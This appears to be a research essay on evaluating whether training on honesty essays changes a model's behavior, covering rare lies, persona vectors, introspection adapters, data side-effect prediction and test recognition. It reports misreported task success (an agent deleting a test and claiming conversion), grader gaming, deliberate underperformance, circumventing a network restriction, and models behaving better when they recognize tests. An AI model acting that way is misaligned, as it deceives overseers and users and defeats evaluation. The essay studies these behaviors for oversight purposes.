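Comparing groups removes any bias that affects both equally, such as a judge scoring every model half a point too high. A bias that interacts with the essays would remain. Models trained on them may use phrases such as "to be candid" more often, and a judge might reward the phrase whether or not the answer is candid. The generosity essays wouldn't control for this because they are less likely to contain such phrases. Asking the judge a factual question, such as whether the summary mentions both failing tests, is safer than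 asking it to rate honesty. People who don't know which group an answer came from should also score a random sample.

### One answer in a thousand

An average of misbehavior scores can hide a rare but serious problem. Suppose a model tells a serious lie on 1 prompt in 1,000, and a judge scores each of those lies 10 out of 10 and every harmless answer 1. The model's average is then 1.009, which rounds to 1.0, the best possible score. At ten million answers a day, the same model would lie 10,000 times a day.

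The audits may not contain a single case. The chance that *n* independent prompts all miss the behavior is 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of prompts | Chance of seeing no lie | Highest lie rate consistent with seeing none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 346 | 71% | 0.9% |
| 2,600 | 7% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

Finding one case is much easier than measuring a change. If the honesty essays halved the rate of lying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the researchers would need about 47,000 prompts per group to detect the difference with 80% power, even with no seed noise. At the original rate, a judge who wrongly flags 1% of honest answers also produces about ten false alarms for every real lie, so someone has to read the flagged answers.

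The average also doesn't show whether the behavior is random or conditional. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 different questions ten times each and finds ten lies. If the lies are spread over ten questions, the model may have a small chance of lying about anything. If all ten are answers to the same question, a user who regularly meets that situation will get a lie every time. The rate is 0.1% in both cases.

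Testers should publish the number of serious cases and the results for each kind of situation alongside the mean. They should also repeat prompts and vary conditions such as the user's identity, the language and the apparent chance of being caught. These tests can't cover every condition. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and lists as a limitation that the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

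Real use provides far more cases than any test. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 4.8 and found that the model tried to get around a network restriction in less than 0.01% of responses. If each session counted as one response, an audit of 2,600 sessions would have at most a 23% chance of including even one example. Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that in about 0.1% of them, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose.

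Other misconduct is much more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one. Records like these show what a model does in practice, but they can't replace the controlled comparison between models trained with and without the essays, because users choose different models for different tasks.

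### Persona vectors

Some instruments look inside the model instead of waiting for it to misbehave. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To obtain one for dishonesty, a researcher has a model answer the same questions under instructions to be dishonest and under instructions to be honest. At a chosen layer of the network, the model's internal activity while it writes an answer is a long list of numbers, *h*. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

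v = mean of h for dishonest answers − mean of h for honest answers

The researcher can then measure how far the activity behind any other answer points in the direction of *v*. In the essay experiment, this gives every answer a number, even when all the answers are acceptably honest, so it might reveal a small shift that a yes-or-no outcome misses. The same *v* works for all 24 models because they start from one checkpoint. In models pretrained separately from different starting weights, the same position in the list can stand for unrelated things, so each model would need its own vector.

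A shift in the vector does not establish that the model's behavior has changed. The instructions to be dishonest may also produce a more theatrical tone, in which case the vector partly measures tone. Further training can also change what a direction represents. The researchers should therefore check that the vector predicts behavior in the trained models before relying on it, and should keep the behavioral probes as the main outcomes.

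### Introspection adapters

Another approach is to train a model to describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune many copies of a base model, each to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then train a single small set of extra weights, called an adapter. When they add the adapter to any of these copies and ask about unusual behavior, the copy describes its habit. They hope the same adapter will work on new models whose habits nobody knows.

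The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with known problems. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about the behavior. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The result is impressive given that training, but a developer who didn't already know the behavior would have ten guesses, at least some of them wrong.

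False reports are common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of its reports mentioned this behavior, compared with 15.8% for models without the problem. One such report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model deliberately underperforms. If 5% of models did so, the report would raise the chance for this model to only about 10%.

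The adapter also seems better at finding a model's behaviors than the reasons behind them. One model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in an automated scorer. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 such behaviors, compared with two for the model alone, but it never revealed their shared goal of getting high scores.

In a test of two AuditBench behaviors, models reported the behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had them. An adapter used to detect the honesty essays' effect would therefore probably be more sensitive if it were trained on the shared checkpoint than on a model already trained on the essays.

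### Predicting side effects from the data

It would be cheaper still to predict the effect of the essays without training any models on them. Wang and colleagues run the proposed training examples through the untrained model and average its internal activity over them. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activity while it answers test questions:

new activity = old activity + α × average activity on the training data

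If training on the data would make the model name pandas more often, the altered model should already do so. The method took 18% of the computing time of fine-tuning the same model for the panda data, and 27% for the New York data. The table compares the predicted and actual percentages of answers naming the favored item.

| Favored item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
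| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method's predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but far too small a change, and for New York it predicted a rise, but the share fell sharply. A real forecast would also be less accurate than these results, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, and a developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't tell which strength is best. Each dataset also consisted entirely of examples with the hidden bias, whereas the 300 essays would be a tiny part of the training text.

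People can try to predict a dataset's effects by reading it. Ye and colleagues gave machine learning researchers examples from 64 of their datasets with surprising side effects and asked which behavior each dataset would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier AI model was right in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models were not reliably better at predicting the behavior.

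The 63% comes from a test that gave researchers a list of behaviors to consider. A developer who reads 300 essays has no such list, so the figure doesn't mean that researchers can foresee 63% of side effects. The datasets also came from a search for effects that are hard to predict, which would make ordinary data look less predictable than it is.

Even 86% accuracy would be inadequate for screening if side effects are rare. Suppose 10 datasets in 1,000 cause a harmful behavior, and a predictor correctly classifies 86% of both the harmful and the harmless datasets. It would flag about 9 harmful datasets and 139 harmless ones, so only about 6% of the flagged datasets would be harmful. The predictor might still be useful, since retraining 148 small models costs much less than retraining 1,000. In the essay experiment, the researchers could collect forecasts from people and models before training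 and add the most plausible side effects to the list of outcomes they measure.

### Models that recognize tests

A further weakness of all behavioral tests is that a model may act differently when it recognizes one. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be artificial. The model easily distinguished fully simulated scenarios from 89 real sessions, even though Anthropic had worked unusually hard to make the simulations realistic. It had more trouble with scenarios that consisted mostly of text from real sessions.

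The UK AI Security Institute also found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could tell real tasks from synthetic copies of them with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic interfered with the model's internal representation of being tested, the model's behavior changed only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring if the interference actually stopped the model from recognizing the tests.

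Recognizing that it is being tested can make a model look better or worse, depending on the model and the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

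*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a tentative experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment used a single, rather obvious trap, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests.

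Knowing how often a model recognizes a test is not enough to correct for its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged test awareness to have shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

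Recognition could hide most of the effect of the honesty essays. Imagine that models in every group give honest answers 95% of the time when they recognize a test. When they don't, the rate is 80% without the essays and 90% with them. If they recognize 80% of the probes, the measured rates are

without the essays: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

with the essays: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%

A true effect of 10 points in ordinary use appears as 2 points, well below the 6 that the study can detect. The study could also overstate the effect if the essays discuss honesty tests and so make the models better at recognizing them. The researchers should measure recognition in each group, build the agent tasks from real sessions where they can, and vary what the prompts reveal about their purpose. Smaller research models probably recognize fewer tests than the leading commercial ones.

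METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined how strong such evidence is. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, partly because the model might recognize them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They thought the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

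That review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. The criticism is about sensitivity. A good result on an alignment test is reassuring only to the extent that a misaligned model would have done worse. For the essay experiment, the minimum detectable effect describes this sensitivity.

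### The case for keeping averages

Averages are still worth publishing because a fixed score lets people compare models from different companies and follow changes over time. Anthropic designed its internal audit specifically for Claude models, so it is hard to use for this purpose, but other developers can run Petri's public scenarios. A tailor-made set of honesty probes would be more sensitive to the essays but would be little help in comparing the resulting model with other developers' models.

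Averages also take little time and effort to produce. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 took more than a hundred hours of expert time, and its staff and tools examined at least tens of thousands of transcripts. A developer comparing dozens of data mixtures can't do that for each one. A reasonable compromise is to run a small set of general and alignment tests on every mixture and reserve the detailed study for data that is likely to affect values.

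The strongest argument for an average defined in advance is that it makes it hard to pick favorable examples. If an audit has 40 independent measures and the essays have no effect, there is an 87% chance that at least one measure will differ significantly at the 5% level. An enthusiast for the essays could report only a measure that improved and illustrate it with two transcripts, and a critic could do the same with one that got worse.

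Impressions from ordinary use have the same problem. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it was overconfident, while a test of overconfidence showed a tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7. Anthropic concedes that some of the feedback doesn't match its measurements, a mismatch nobody would have noticed from the complaints alone. The complaints may come from a few memorable conversations, or the test may be too narrow, since it only covers questions about an unfamiliar command-line tool.

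An average can be more sensitive to a broad effect than the individual measures are. If the essays improved 12 measures of honesty by the same amount and the noise in each was independent, averaging them would cut the noise by a factor of about 3.5. If they improved only one of the 12, averaging would dilute the effect. The researchers don't know beforehand which will happen, so they should publish the average together with all 12 results and the number of serious cases each result is based on.
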